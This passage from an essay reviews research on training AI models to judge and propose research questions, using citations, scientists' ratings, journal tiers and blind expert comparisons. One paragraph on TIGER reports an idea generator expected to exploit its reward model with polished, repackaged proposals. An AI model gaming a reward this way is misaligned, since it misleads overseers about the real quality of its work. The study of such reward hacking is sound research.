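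Excluding old ideas makes questions more varied, but it doesn't make them better. In Fujimura's study, Claude Opus 5.5 scored the first drafts 2 or 3 out of 5 for novelty and 2 for generality. Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder then reviewed each final paper twice, giving average scores of 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty and 3.2 and 3.4 for the research question. In 19 of the 20 reviews, they judged the main answer partly predictable from the design of the study.

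All of these evaluators were AI models, and Fujimura did not calibrate their scores against human judgements. The evaluators might undervalue unusual questions, or apply the same standards for a good question as the researcher model. Five runs with one research model are a small sample. However, human reviewers found a related weakness in another system. *FARS* (2026) reports that volunteers wrote 282 reviews, covering 140 of the system's 166 machine-written papers, and repeatedly faulted the papers for narrow experiments.

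Fujimura also cites *After42*, a 2026 report by Fan Nie, Zihao Wang and colleagues, in which experts in mathematics, statistics, theoretical computer science and physics judged whether an AI system's proposed research questions were interesting. Expert judgment is a better test than asking more models, but it is still a prediction about work that nobody has done.

### More questions than anyone can pursue

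Research questions were plentiful before machines began to write them. For *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), researchers collected open mathematical problems from papers, web pages and workshop problem sessions. They found 20,835 problems in 1,233 documents before removing near duplicates. A language model can quickly add hundreds more, so a shortage of questions can't be holding research back.

Good questions are harder to count. Chen and Jiang's verdict and the low novelty scores in Fujimura's study both suggest that machines rarely produce outstanding ones. But a few of the 665 geometry problems could be excellent without anyone knowing it yet. Lenat thought one of AM's best ideas was a distraction. Good questions may therefore seem scarce partly because machines produce few of them and partly because people don't always recognise them.

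Better problem solvers could help select questions by trying many quickly and discarding those with trivial answers, such as the easy version of the exotic-sphere problem. But they could also make selection harder. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) reports the mathematician Terence Tao's warning about a "flattening of the difficulty profile" of a field. Researchers who can hand any question to an AI may lose their feel for which questions are difficult and which would be valuable, making the few far-reaching ones harder to identify. Unless a model can learn to make that judgement, people have to do it. A geometer who spent one working day on each of Chen and Jiang's problems would need more than two and a half years.

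## Learning to judge which questions matter

Generating questions is of limited use if an expert has to check each one. In 2026 several research groups trained models to sort them instead. The groups needed many examples of better and worse research ideas, and they used citations, journal decisions and scientists' ratings to tell which were which. Whether these are the right examples depends on what makes a problem worth working on.

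### What makes a problem important

Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, used to ask the chemists at his lunch table what the important problems in their field were, and later why they weren't working on them. In his 1986 talk *You and Your Research*, he said that a problem is important only if there is a reasonable way to attack it, however large its consequences. He and his colleagues didn't work on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because nobody had a reasonable way to attack them. By this test, the importance of a problem changes as methods improve. Measuring the speed of light was of interest in Galileo's time, but nobody had a workable method until much later.

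Thomas Kuhn's essay *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977) lists five values that scientists use to choose between theories: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Fruitfulness, which means leading to new findings, applies most directly to questions. Kuhn pointed out that scientists who share all five values can still disagree, because the values are vague and can conflict. Copernicus's astronomy was simpler than Ptolemy's in some respects, but it was no more accurate and clashed with the physics of the time. Kuhn thought such disagreement was useful, because a field explores both theories when some scientists back the new one and others back the old one.

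Hamming's test and Kuhn's fruitfulness both depend on what later work will find, so a developer training a model has to replace them with something people have already recorded.

### A judge trained on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and they measure the impact of a paper p by the citations it can be expected to receive:

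I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

Here cₜ(p) is the number of new citations in year t, and E stands for the expected value. Nobody can observe the whole sum, so they used the citations each paper had received so far. They trained a model called Scientific Judge in three steps:

1. They took 2.1 million papers posted on the preprint server arXiv up to 2024 and formed 720,341 pairs. The papers in a pair came from the same field and about the same time, but one had significantly more citations.
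2. The model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned in writing, and picked the paper it expected to have more citations. It made several attempts at each pair.
3. Each attempt earned a reward r of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Training then made an attempt more or less likely according to how it compared with the other attempts at the same pair:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average r) / standard deviation of r

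Suppose the model makes eight attempts and six are right. Each right attempt gets a value of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73, so training moves the model towards the reasoning that led to right answers. Using citation counts to determine which answers are right turns a matter of judgement into a task with a verifiable reward.

In the tests, the model judged each pair of papers twice, in opposite orders, and got credit only if it was right both times. A model that guessed at random would score 25%, and one that always picked the first paper would score zero. The smallest model improved from 5.3% to 61.9%, but much of that gain may have come from learning to pick the same paper in both orders. The table shows two stronger models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters.

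| Test | 4B before | 4B after | 30B before | 30B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 58.1% | 77.3% | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 64.7% | 80.9% | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Mathematics, after training only on computer science | 71.1% | 77.9% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Physics, after training only on computer science | 51.8% | 60.6% | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 65.3% | 79.4% | 76.8% | 88.5% |
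| Online attention | 70.5% | 82.6% | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The results on 2025 papers make it unlikely that the judge had merely memorised which papers became famous. Its gains also persisted on papers that came out after the developers released the underlying models. The judge improved in fields it was not trained on, but by less. Training only on computer science raised the larger model's physics score by 6.5 points, compared with 16.8 points for training on every field. Some of what the judge learned therefore applies across fields, though much of it seems to be specific to each one.

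Recognising well-known laboratories or popular topics can't explain all of the judge's improvement from training. Tong and colleagues tested this with 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and came from the same subfield and quarter of the year, and with 245 pairs on closely matched topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points.

General-purpose models already had much of this ability. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% on the main test without special training, and it beat the larger judge in computer science. This supports the view that taste is learnable, since GPT-5.4 had apparently learned a good deal about what scientists cite from ordinary training.

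But these tests don't isolate the choice of question. An abstract usually reports what the researchers found, so the judge sees the answer along with the question, whereas research taste means judging a question before the work is done. A paper that answers an ordinary question brilliantly may receive more citations than one that asks a better question but gets an unclear result. Pairs with a large gap in citations are also easier to judge than many real decisions, such as choosing between two good projects. And because the data contain only published work, the judge gets little practice at rejecting problems like antigravity.

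### A proposer rewarded by the judge

Tong and colleagues then used the smaller judge as a reward model to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose ideas. The proposer reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes a group of G follow-up ideas. The judge compares every idea with every other, and each idea's reward is its win rate:

rᵢ = (number of other ideas that idea i beats) / (G − 1)

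In a group of eight, an idea that beats six of the other seven gets a reward of 0.86, its win rate. Training then uses the same formula as before to raise or lower the likelihood of each idea. Using the win rate avoids having to give any idea an absolute score, which is harder than judging which of two ideas is better.

After the larger proposer was trained on 4,000 papers from the first seven months of 2025, its ideas beat those of its untrained version in 81.5% of comparisons, and in 83.0% for follow-ups to papers from later in the year. Its average win rate against GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro rose from 30% to 54%.

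A control experiment weakens these figures as evidence for the value of citation data. When Tong and colleagues trained the proposer using an ordinary language model with no citation training as the judge, the proposer still beat its untrained version in 73.0% of comparisons. Most of the improvement therefore came from training with a judge at all, and the citation data added 8.5 points.

The evaluators were also language models. Three of them voted on which idea had more potential impact, and nobody carried out the ideas. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) warns that automated judges tend to favour conventional ideas and discard novel ones. The experiment can't show whether the proposer learned to suggest better research or only to write proposals that language models prefer. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation may not fully reflect the ideas' impact.

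### Asking scientists before anyone does the work

Scientists can rate an idea before anyone has tested it, which keeps their judgment of the question separate from its answer. The largest survey of this kind is *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from a group led by James Evans at the University of Chicago. It started with 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A model extracted the puzzle and its background from each paper but left out the authors' hypothesis. One puzzle was why group loans, in which every member is liable if one defaults, have higher repayment rates than loans to similar individuals.

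Twenty-six language models generated hypotheses for these puzzles. Each author received five hypotheses for their own puzzle and rated each from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and how willing they would be to adopt it. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

In their ratings, scientists gave more weight to a hypothesis's probability than to its novelty or feasibility. When an author rated one hypothesis a point higher than another on probability, willingness to adopt it was 0.31 points higher. The same difference in novelty or feasibility raised willingness by only 0.12 or 0.13 points. Authors also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they considered these less novel. A model trained on such ratings would learn to give higher scores to safe ideas close to existing work.

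The models also rarely proposed null hypotheses, which claim that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. For the loans, a null hypothesis might be that shared liability makes no difference, and that reliable borrowers are more likely to join groups. Scientists seldom proposed null hypotheses either, but every model did so less often. The stronger claim in the abstract is that no model proposed them spontaneously. Bao and colleagues argue that a null hypothesis is interesting only if people in the field expect an effect, and that models are exposed to few examples because researchers leave many negative results unpublished.

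Three language models rated the same hypotheses, and their ratings agreed only weakly with the scientists'. The correlation never exceeded 0.35, partly because the models gave almost everything a middling score. They did somewhat better when choosing between two hypotheses, matching the scientist's preference 53% to 61% of the time. All three were 2025 models, so newer ones may do better.

Bao and colleagues then trained a reward model on the scientists' preferences. It gives each hypothesis a score s, and training adjusts the scores so that they predict which of two hypotheses a scientist rated higher:

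P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(a) − s(b)))

The predicted chance is 50% if the scores are equal and 73% with a one-point lead. Their version also pushes scores further apart when the scientist's ratings were further apart. On preferences left out of its training data, the biology model was right 69% of the time for novelty, 67% for probability and 62% for feasibility. In social science, the figures were 64%, 67% and 62%.

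These accuracies look modest, but human judgements are inconsistent too. Bao and colleagues found in reviews of 26,731 conference submissions that when one reviewer preferred one paper to another, a second reviewer agreed 61% of the time. The comparison is rough because the reviewers were scoring finished papers rather than hypotheses, but it suggests that a model can't get close to 100% when the people it imitates often disagree. Feasibility, the rating closest to Hamming's requirement of an attack, was the hardest of the three to predict in both fields.

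### Learning from what journals accept

Individual reviewers may be inconsistent, but thousands of their decisions together can contain a clearer pattern. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained models to predict which of four tiers of journal had published an article. They reduced each article to a short pitch of its research question and theoretical framing, without the methods, results, authors or journal. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

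The accuracy of the best model in each of the eight fields ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. Because the pitches leave out the results, these scores are more direct evidence about choosing questions than Scientific Judge provides. But the pitches come from finished papers, and the researchers may have reworked their questions after seeing the data.

In management, Gong and colleagues gave the same pitches to 48 journal editors and editorial board members. When the experts' majority vote wasn't tied, it was right 41.6% of the time, against 59.2% for the best model. This doesn't establish that the model has better taste, because it had trained on 4,479 pitches labelled in the same way as the test, while the editors had only their general experience. Editors also normally see a paper's methods and results before deciding, so a top journal may publish a good paper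 whose question is unremarkable.

The comparison with untrained models is more informative about tacit judgement. Eleven leading language models averaged only 31.1% when given instructions based on experts' advice about what separates the tiers. A model with 4 billion parameters did far better after training on examples. Polanyi would have expected the instructions to fall short, but the trained model learned at least some of what the instructions left out. Gong and colleagues describe scientific judgement as *collective* tacit knowledge, the kind that Harry Collins linked to taking part in a society. They argue that a field's publishing decisions record its standards, even if no member can state them.

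Gong and colleagues also object to citations as training data because they take years to build up, depend partly on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections, and aren't available when reviewers judge a new paper. Journal tiers avoid the delay but still depend on prestige, since someone has to rank the journals. In management, experts in the field did the ranking.

### Interest and individual taste

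Predicting citations well doesn't guarantee finding ideas that scientists want to think about. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* (Gu and Krenn, 2026) describes SciMuse, a system that links scientific concepts appearing together in any of 58 million papers. It predicts whether papers combining two concepts for the first time would get at least ten citations within three years. A language model then turns a pair of concepts into a proposal for a collaboration between two researchers.

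In the study, 110 research group leaders at the Max Planck Society, a German research organisation, rated 4,451 of these proposals from 1 to 5 for interest. The average was 2.40. Proposals built from pairs with high predicted citations averaged 2.35, and those built from random pairs averaged 2.45. Gu and Krenn call this weak evidence that the high-citation ideas were less interesting, and the gap could be chance. But choosing concepts for their predicted citations didn't make the proposals more interesting. Proposals using concepts that already had many citations tended to have higher predicted citations but lower interest ratings, perhaps because specialists had heard similar ideas before.

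Interest was somewhat predictable. Gu and Krenn trained a small network on the ratings and some features of the concepts, without showing it the proposals. About half of the proposals the network ranked first had received a 4 or 5, compared with about a quarter of all proposals. GPT-4o did nearly as well when it compared proposals in pairs, without access to the ratings. Doubling the share of interesting proposals would be useful to someone with hundreds to sort through. However, Gu and Krenn distinguish interest from importance. A scientist may find an idea interesting and still have good reasons not to pursue it.

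Interest also varies from person to person, and a citation count averages over these differences. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a separate reward model for each of five raters (two PhD researchers and three language models). Each rater scored the same 2,000 ideas. The table shows how often a reward model correctly predicted which of two ideas a PhD researcher had rated higher.

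| Reward model trained on ratings by | Researcher 1's preferences | Researcher 2's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 77% | 75% |
| Researcher 2 | 75% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60% | 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 46% |

The two researchers' tastes were similar enough that a model of one could predict the other fairly well. The models trained on ratings by language models did much worse, though they also received a literature review as input, so the comparison isn't exact. Two people can't represent scientists in general, but these results are a reason not to assume that a language model's preferences match a researcher's.

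TIGER then used each reward model to train a small idea generator. Researcher 1 preferred its ideas to GPT-4.1's in 19 of 30 comparisons, and Researcher 2 did so in 17 of 30. Both results could be due to chance, and GPT-4.1 is an old model.

### Why predicting citations may not amount to taste

Citations partly measure fashion, because more people are in a position to cite a modest paper on a crowded topic than an excellent paper on a neglected one. Matching papers by topic reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since some approaches within a topic are also more fashionable than others. In one of Tong and colleagues' examples, the judge correctly favoured a paper on a training algorithm over one on generating training data. Its reasoning mentioned both that algorithms stay useful for longer and "citation momentum". Longevity is a reason to value the work, but momentum only predicts that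 other people will cite it.

The best reply is that the judge also predicted reviewers' scores, although it was trained only on citations. Reviewers usually score a paper before it has collected many citations, so the two measures must have something in common besides accumulated visibility. That could be the quality of the work, but it could also be fashion, which influences reviewers too.

Another objection is that judging work by a community's verdict can penalise work that breaks with the community's views. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in 1866, and biologists mostly ignored them until 1900. A judge trained on citations from the 1880s would have learned to rank papers like his near the bottom. Tong and colleagues accept that some important papers receive few citations at first, and suggest modelling how citations change over time. That could help with work that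 a field recognises after ten years, but the developer would have to wait ten years for the labels. Methods may also change in that time, so a problem that had no reasonable approach when the citations began to accumulate could have one by the time the model learns from them.

A judge that is accurate on ideas people wrote without knowing about it may also be much less accurate on ideas from a model trained to score well with it. Gu and colleagues expected TIGER's generator to exploit the reward model with polished descriptions and repackaged literature, so they subtracted penalties for weaknesses such as low novelty and invented claims. They then removed parts of the system and had GPT-5.6 Terra, whose preferences the reward model was meant to learn, compare the reduced versions with the full system. The version with the reward model but no penalties won only 7 of 76 comparisons, while the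 version with the penalties but no reward model won 25. The reward model predicted Terra's preferences correctly 77% of the time, but it was still a poor guide for the generator without the penalties.

### Where people get their taste

Human researchers learn from similar signals. A doctoral student finds out which papers people cite, which ones top journals accept and which ideas make a supervisor lose interest. If these signals are too crude for a machine to learn taste from, it is hard to see how a student could. People also optimise proxies, for example by choosing safe projects that will produce enough papers for a promotion. On this view, a model trained on citations to judge research has the same flaws as the scientific community, but its training covers more papers than any scientist has read.

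The reply is a strong answer to the claim that machines can't acquire ordinary professional judgement. It is a weaker answer to the claim that they can't match the best researchers, who are valuable partly when they disagree with the majority. Researchers also learn from more than other people's approval. A student who spends a year on a bad problem finds out *why* it was bad, perhaps because the effect was too small to measure or because the answer depended on an arbitrary definition. A citation count doesn't include that information. A machine that carried out its own projects could learn this way too, but Scientific Judge and the reward models in these studies learned only from people's reactions.

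Human judges also differ because they trained under different supervisors, read different papers and had different failures, so one laboratory may accept a project that another rejects. Kuhn thought this kind of disagreement protected science from backing a single theory too early. If thousands of laboratories used the same trained judge, its mistakes would affect them all. Developers could train many judges on different people's ratings, as in TIGER, but laboratories might still prefer whichever one best predicted success with funders and journals.

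Bao and colleagues distinguish learning a community's current taste, which they consider feasible, from learning the practice through which that taste changes. Scientists argue about what counts as novel or plausible, and their standards shift as they make discoveries. Developers could keep up with these shifts by retraining a judge on each year's papers. But if researchers had used the previous judge to choose their projects, the new citations would partly reflect its rankings. Questions it had ranked low would rarely become papers, so the next judge would have few examples from which to learn that some of them were good.

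## Measuring the quality of formulations produced by AI

Reward models such as Scientific Judge predict how people will react to research. To judge whether an AI's own questions are good, researchers need a standard of quality and a way to check proposals against it.

### What makes a formulation good

A good research question is unresolved, answerable, specific and consequential. The question of whether any exotic sphere can be a soul is specific but already resolved. How to build an antigravity machine is a consequential question, but not yet an answerable one. "How do galaxies evolve?" is unresolved and consequential, but too vague. Questions about AM's set of even primes are specific and answerable, but inconsequential.

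A reader can usually tell whether a question is specific just by reading it. Checking whether it is unresolved takes a literature search, which can miss relevant work. Often nobody knows whether a question is answerable or consequential until someone has worked on it. The requirements can also conflict. "Does sleep improve memory?" is consequential but vague, and a more specific version, such as "Do 20 students remember more word pairs after a 90-minute nap?", is unlikely to change anyone's mind.

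Most studies test whole research proposals, which combine a question with a method for answering it, so their scores don't measure the quality of the question alone. The table lists the main ways of measuring quality.

| Method | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings | Whether specialists find a proposal new, feasible and worthwhile before anyone does the work | Experts disagree, and may reward detail and polish |
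| Carrying out the idea | Whether it works in practice | It is slow and expensive, and a short project can't reveal long-term importance |
| Recovery of a held-out paper | Whether a system can reach an idea that a researcher really had | A good but different idea fails, and the model may have read the paper |
| Comparison with what a field did next | Whether a system makes the same choices as researchers, across thousands of papers | It rewards following the crowd |
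| LLM judges (language models that rate proposals in place of people) | How thousands of proposals compare, at low cost | They may prefer writing that resembles their own |

### Ratings before and after the work

Two linked studies from Stanford University compare the first two methods. In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto ran a blinded comparison with more than 100 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Reviewers rated the AI-generated ideas significantly more novel than the experts' ideas, and gave them higher average scores for excitement and expected effectiveness.

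In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first study. Each researcher chose a topic and received a randomly assigned idea on it, without being told the idea's source. Nineteen ideas came from people and 24 from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers could change details such as the choice of dataset, but not the central method. They spent an average of 103 hours on their projects and wrote each one up as a short paper. Another 58 experts then wrote 181 blind reviews of the finished projects. The table shows the average scores for these 43 ideas, on a scale from 1 to 10.

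| | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, before | 4.91 | 4.40 | 4.83 | 4.60 |
| AI ideas, before | 5.78 | 5.65 | 6.00 | 5.38 |
| Human ideas, after | 4.90 | 4.48 | 4.78 | 3.97 |
| AI ideas, after | 4.73 | 3.90 | 4.13 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas started with a significant lead on all four measures and lost it. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, most of which barely changed. The human ideas finished slightly ahead, but that lead could be due to chance. It is statistically significant on most measures if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but several reviews of the same project are not independent evidence. With one average score per project, none of the final differences is significant.

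The ratings given before the ideas were carried out also predicted the later ratings poorly. Most correlations were weak, and the AI ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to be less exciting afterwards. This is a serious problem for every study that relies on ratings of untested proposals, including studies that favour humans.

Testing ideas by carrying them out also has limits. Researchers given AI ideas spent an average of 94 hours on them, compared with 113 for those given human ideas, though reviewers found both groups' work about equally faithful to the original ideas. A reviewer asked to rate effectiveness will also mark down a project whose answer is no, even though the question can still have been worth asking. Si and colleagues chose the seven topics and asked for ideas that would fit into three months, so the experiment tested whether a proposed method worked more than whether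 the question mattered. The model dates from 2024, and ratings of newer models' ideas may fall less once the ideas are carried out.

### How far reviewers agree

For *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected more than 6,000 blind comparisons of AI-generated research proposals from 105 computer science researchers. For each task, they gave every AI system the titles and abstracts of the works a published paper cited, but not the paper itself. The system had to find a gap in that literature and propose a method. A researcher who knew the field then compared two proposals on novelty, feasibility, significance, specificity and overall quality. The first four are close to the requirements for a good question. None of the proposals came from people, so the results rank AI systems only against one another.

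When two researchers judged the same pair of proposals, they agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The first figure looks much worse than the second, perhaps because many disagreements were about whether either proposal was better, rather than which one. The conference reviewers studied by Bao and colleagues agreed at a similar rate.

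The ranking of systems was much more stable than the individual judgements. When Chen and colleagues repeatedly dropped half of the researchers and recalculated the ranking, its average correlation with the full ranking was 0.98. Individual disagreements largely cancel out over thousands of votes. Expert ratings can therefore be good evidence that one system beats another but poor evidence about any single proposal, and a scientist choosing a project needs evidence about single proposals.

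A stable ranking can still reflect the wrong qualities. Among systems of similar strength, researchers preferred the longer proposal in 53% to 59% of comparisons, depending on the criterion. The highest-rated systems wrote detailed proposals with formulas, algorithms and experimental plans, while the lowest-rated wrote something closer to an abstract. The systems' scores on the five criteria also correlated above 0.95. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that one general reasoning ability underlies all five. But reviewers who like a proposal may score it higher on every criterion, in which case scoring novelty and feasibility separately adds little information.

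### When AI models do the judging

Chen and colleagues also asked 14 language models to judge the same pairs. The best, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, matched the human verdict on overall quality 72.6% of the time, compared with 50.6% for guessing. Most of the others scored between 60% and 66%. Newer models may do better, but no judge could come close to 100% because the humans often disagreed with each other.

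The judges did worst on feasibility, where the best score was 64.6% and only three models scored above 60%. Feasibility was also the hardest rating for Bao and colleagues' reward models to predict. This weakness matters because the Stanford experiment suggests that AI ideas tend to have practical problems that are not obvious.

A study from Kavli IPMU, a physics and mathematics institute at the University of Tokyo, found a different fault. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, by Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, started with eight projects that experts had devised without AI. For each project, one researcher and three AI assistants each wrote a one-page plan from the same title, background and goal. Four physicists and two newer AI models then scored the 32 plans from 1 to 5 without being told who had written them.

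The physicists gave the human plans an average score of 3.52 and the AI plans 3.51. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the human plans 3.59 and the AI plans 4.47, and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 gave them 3.47 and 4.41. Both AI reviewers thus scored the AI plans almost a point higher. Both gave their highest scores to plans written by ChatGPT, so they were not favouring their own developer's model. The AI reviewers also correctly identified the source of all 32 plans, while the physicists were right between 59% and 88% of the time.

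One explanation is that the AI reviewers applied the scoring guide literally. Under the guide, plans earned credit for having a clear structure and naming the necessary tools and data, which AI plans usually do. The reviewers' preference for AI plans was strongest on those two points and much weaker on whether the methods suited the scientific goal. Liu and colleagues worry that widespread AI review would reward an "AI style" over scientific substance. The same risk applies to the AI reviews in Fujimura's study.

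The physicists gave the human and AI plans equal scores on average, but this is limited evidence that AI can plan as well as people. They preferred the human plan in five of the eight projects, and the AI plans had their largest lead in a project where the human plan was unusually thin and scored only 2.4. The comparison therefore depended heavily on how much effort each researcher had put in. It also tested only planning, because people had already chosen the problems.

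### Recovering a paper that already exists

Comparing an AI's idea with a real paper avoids asking anyone for an opinion. In the simplest version, a system receives the works that a paper cites and succeeds if it proposes the paper's idea. But the list of references is a strong hint, because researchers chose it knowing what their paper was about, much as BACON's programmers chose its columns knowing Kepler's law.

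Chen and colleagues object that this kind of test measures reconstruction of a known idea rather than the ability to think of new ones. Their data also suggest that it doesn't measure what experts value, since systems whose proposals came closer to the hidden papers did not receive better ratings for overall quality (correlation −0.04) or novelty (−0.08).

A better use of real papers is to compare the kinds of ideas that people and machines produce. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) took 11,683 papers from machine learning and the natural sciences and reconstructed four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired each one. They gave nine language models the titles and abstracts of these earlier works to generate ideas from. Another model then sorted every idea by its motivation and its method, using seven categories for each.

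The models proposed connecting existing work more often than human researchers did. Bridging separate literatures, methods or bodies of evidence was the motivation for 12.1% of the human ideas, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% of the models'. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of the human ideas and in 22.5% to 38.7% of the models'. Human researchers more often replaced one faulty component or separated two mechanisms that others had treated as one.

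Extra reasoning made the overuse of bridging ideas worse. When Chen, Zhao and Cohan switched on reasoning mode, the share of these ideas rose from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Summaries of the full papers didn't help either. If formulating a problem were ordinary problem solving, extra reasoning should arguably produce a wider range of ideas, although neither of these models is among the strongest.

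Part of the difference may come from the task. Anyone given six papers and asked for a new idea will be tempted to combine them, whereas the original authors also had failed experiments, colleagues and years of experience to draw on. Rewording the request made little difference, but every version started from a small set of papers. The human ideas had also survived research and publication, while the models had a single attempt.

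A model's ideas can be good individually and still cover a narrow range. According to the automatic scoring, Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas identified a precise obstacle slightly more often than the human ideas did, but they still leaned towards bridging. A scientist who asks for one idea might be happy with the result, but a field that relied on such models for all its ideas would get far too many proposals to unify things.

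### Predicting what a field will do next

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) compares AI proposals with the later work of an entire research community. It covers four areas: machine learning systems, code generation, automated research, and world models (AI models that predict how an environment will change). For each area, AI agents searched a collection of literature frozen at the end of 2025 and wrote proposals. Zhong and colleagues compared these proposals with 11,566 papers that human researchers released between January and August 2026.

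The agents used six language models and worked under four conditions. Some knew only the definition of their area, some received a research topic, and some received a map of the area's most common tasks and methods. The rest received topics and could also read one another's earlier proposals. Zhong and colleagues collected more than 90,000 proposals, including extra ones to test whether more proposals helped.

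The first score measures whether the agents build on the same literature as people. The overlap between two documents is the number of works they both cite, divided by the number that either cites. Suppose one human paper cites works A, B, C and D, and another cites E, F, G and H. An agent writes two proposals, one citing A, B, C and X and the other citing A, B, D and Y.

1. Each proposal shares three works with the first human paper, out of five that either cites. Each proposal's best overlap is therefore 3/5, and the average is 0.6.
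2. The first human paper's best overlap with a proposal is also 0.6, but the second paper's is 0, so the average from the human side is 0.3.
3. The score combines the two averages: 2 × 0.6 × 0.3 / (0.6 + 0.3) = 0.4.

The agent loses marks because both of its proposals resemble the same human paper.

The second score compares ideas. A language model summarises each document's type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For each human paper, a search picks out the five most similar proposals, and another model decides which parts of the summaries match. Rare matches count for more. If a fraction p of the human papers match another human paper on some part, that part has a weight of

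w = −log₂ p

Among the human papers on machine learning systems, 28% shared a problem with another human paper, but only 4% shared an approach. The weights are about 1.8 for the problem, 1.2 for the motivation, 4.6 for the approach and 3.8 for the plan, and the type of contribution adds very little. So a human paper counts as only about a quarter matched if its problem and motivation appear among the proposals but its approach and plan do not.

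Scoring human papers against one another in the same way gives a baseline, called the human level. The agents reached about 26% of this level on citations and 18% on ideas, and no group of agents reached half of it on either score. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals helped only a little. Memory of the 2026 papers can't explain the agents' successes, because the two models trained before 2026 matched more human ideas than the four newer ones.

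### Directions and approaches

The most surprising result is where the agents fell short. The table shows the percentage of human papers in machine learning systems that the agents matched on each part of the idea when given a topic.

| Compared with | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other human papers | 28.3% | 42.6% | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout's proposals | 10.0% | 20.3% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
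| DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals | 1.8% | 3.0% | 0.1% | 0.04% |

Some drop from left to right is natural, because people also share problems more often than approaches. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash falls much further behind the human level on approaches and plans than on problems. Averaged over all settings, Llama 4 Scout is at about a third of the human level on every part.

One of the examples concerns large models made of many smaller networks, called experts. Loading the experts a model needs slows it down. The human researchers retrained the component that chooses experts so that it would reuse recent ones. One AI proposal addressed the same problem without changing the model, by predicting which experts it would need so that the computer could load them early. That may be a good idea, but it counts as a miss on approach because it differs from what the researchers did.

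Zhong and colleagues also sorted documents by broad task and method. In automated research, DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents that received topics and read one another's work covered nearly all of the human researchers' tasks and most of their methods, but only about half of their combinations of task and method. Even when a combination matched, the agents rarely arrived at the same specific ideas. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the agents' main weakness is turning a recognised problem into a concrete approach, rather than finding directions to work on.

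The agents did comparatively well at finding what to study and why, and worse at deciding how to study it. This is evidence against the simple form of the claim that formulation is harder to automate than solving, under which a machine should struggle to find a worthwhile problem and do well once it has one. Choosing an approach lies on the border between formulating and solving, because it comes after somebody has noticed the problem but often before anyone has a test that a machine could use to check its progress.

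However, the agents with broad coverage had received their topics from Zhong and colleagues. Without assigned topics, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals covered only 36 kinds of task, compared with 200 in the human papers. Even with a topic, it matched human researchers' specific problems in machine learning systems at about 6% of the human level. The agents can follow a field's broad directions much better when given topics, but they still rarely pose the same specific problems as human researchers.

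### Different from the field, or worse than it

A low score for matching doesn't prove that a proposal is bad. Mendel's experiments were far from his field's interests, and a proposal that far from its own field's interests would score close to zero. To check quality separately, Zhong and colleagues asked 11 experienced reviewers to assess 96 AI proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without knowing which were which. Each document received two reviews. The table shows average scores converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

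| | Presentation | Soundness | Feasibility | Expected success | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 papers | 62.5 | 49.8 | 75.4 | 70.7 | 49.5 |
| All AI proposals | 58.2 | 38.5 | 63.8 | 50.4 | 38.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals | 75.0 | 51.0 | 67.2 | 61.7 | 46.9 |

The AI proposals scored closest to the papers on presentation and furthest below them on expected success. This fits the Stanford finding that AI ideas look better as proposals than they do once carried out. However, the reviewers saw each document's abstract, and the abstract of a finished paper often reports that the method worked. Researchers also tend to abandon failed projects without writing them up. Both would raise the papers' scores for expected success even if the original ideas had been no better than the AI's.

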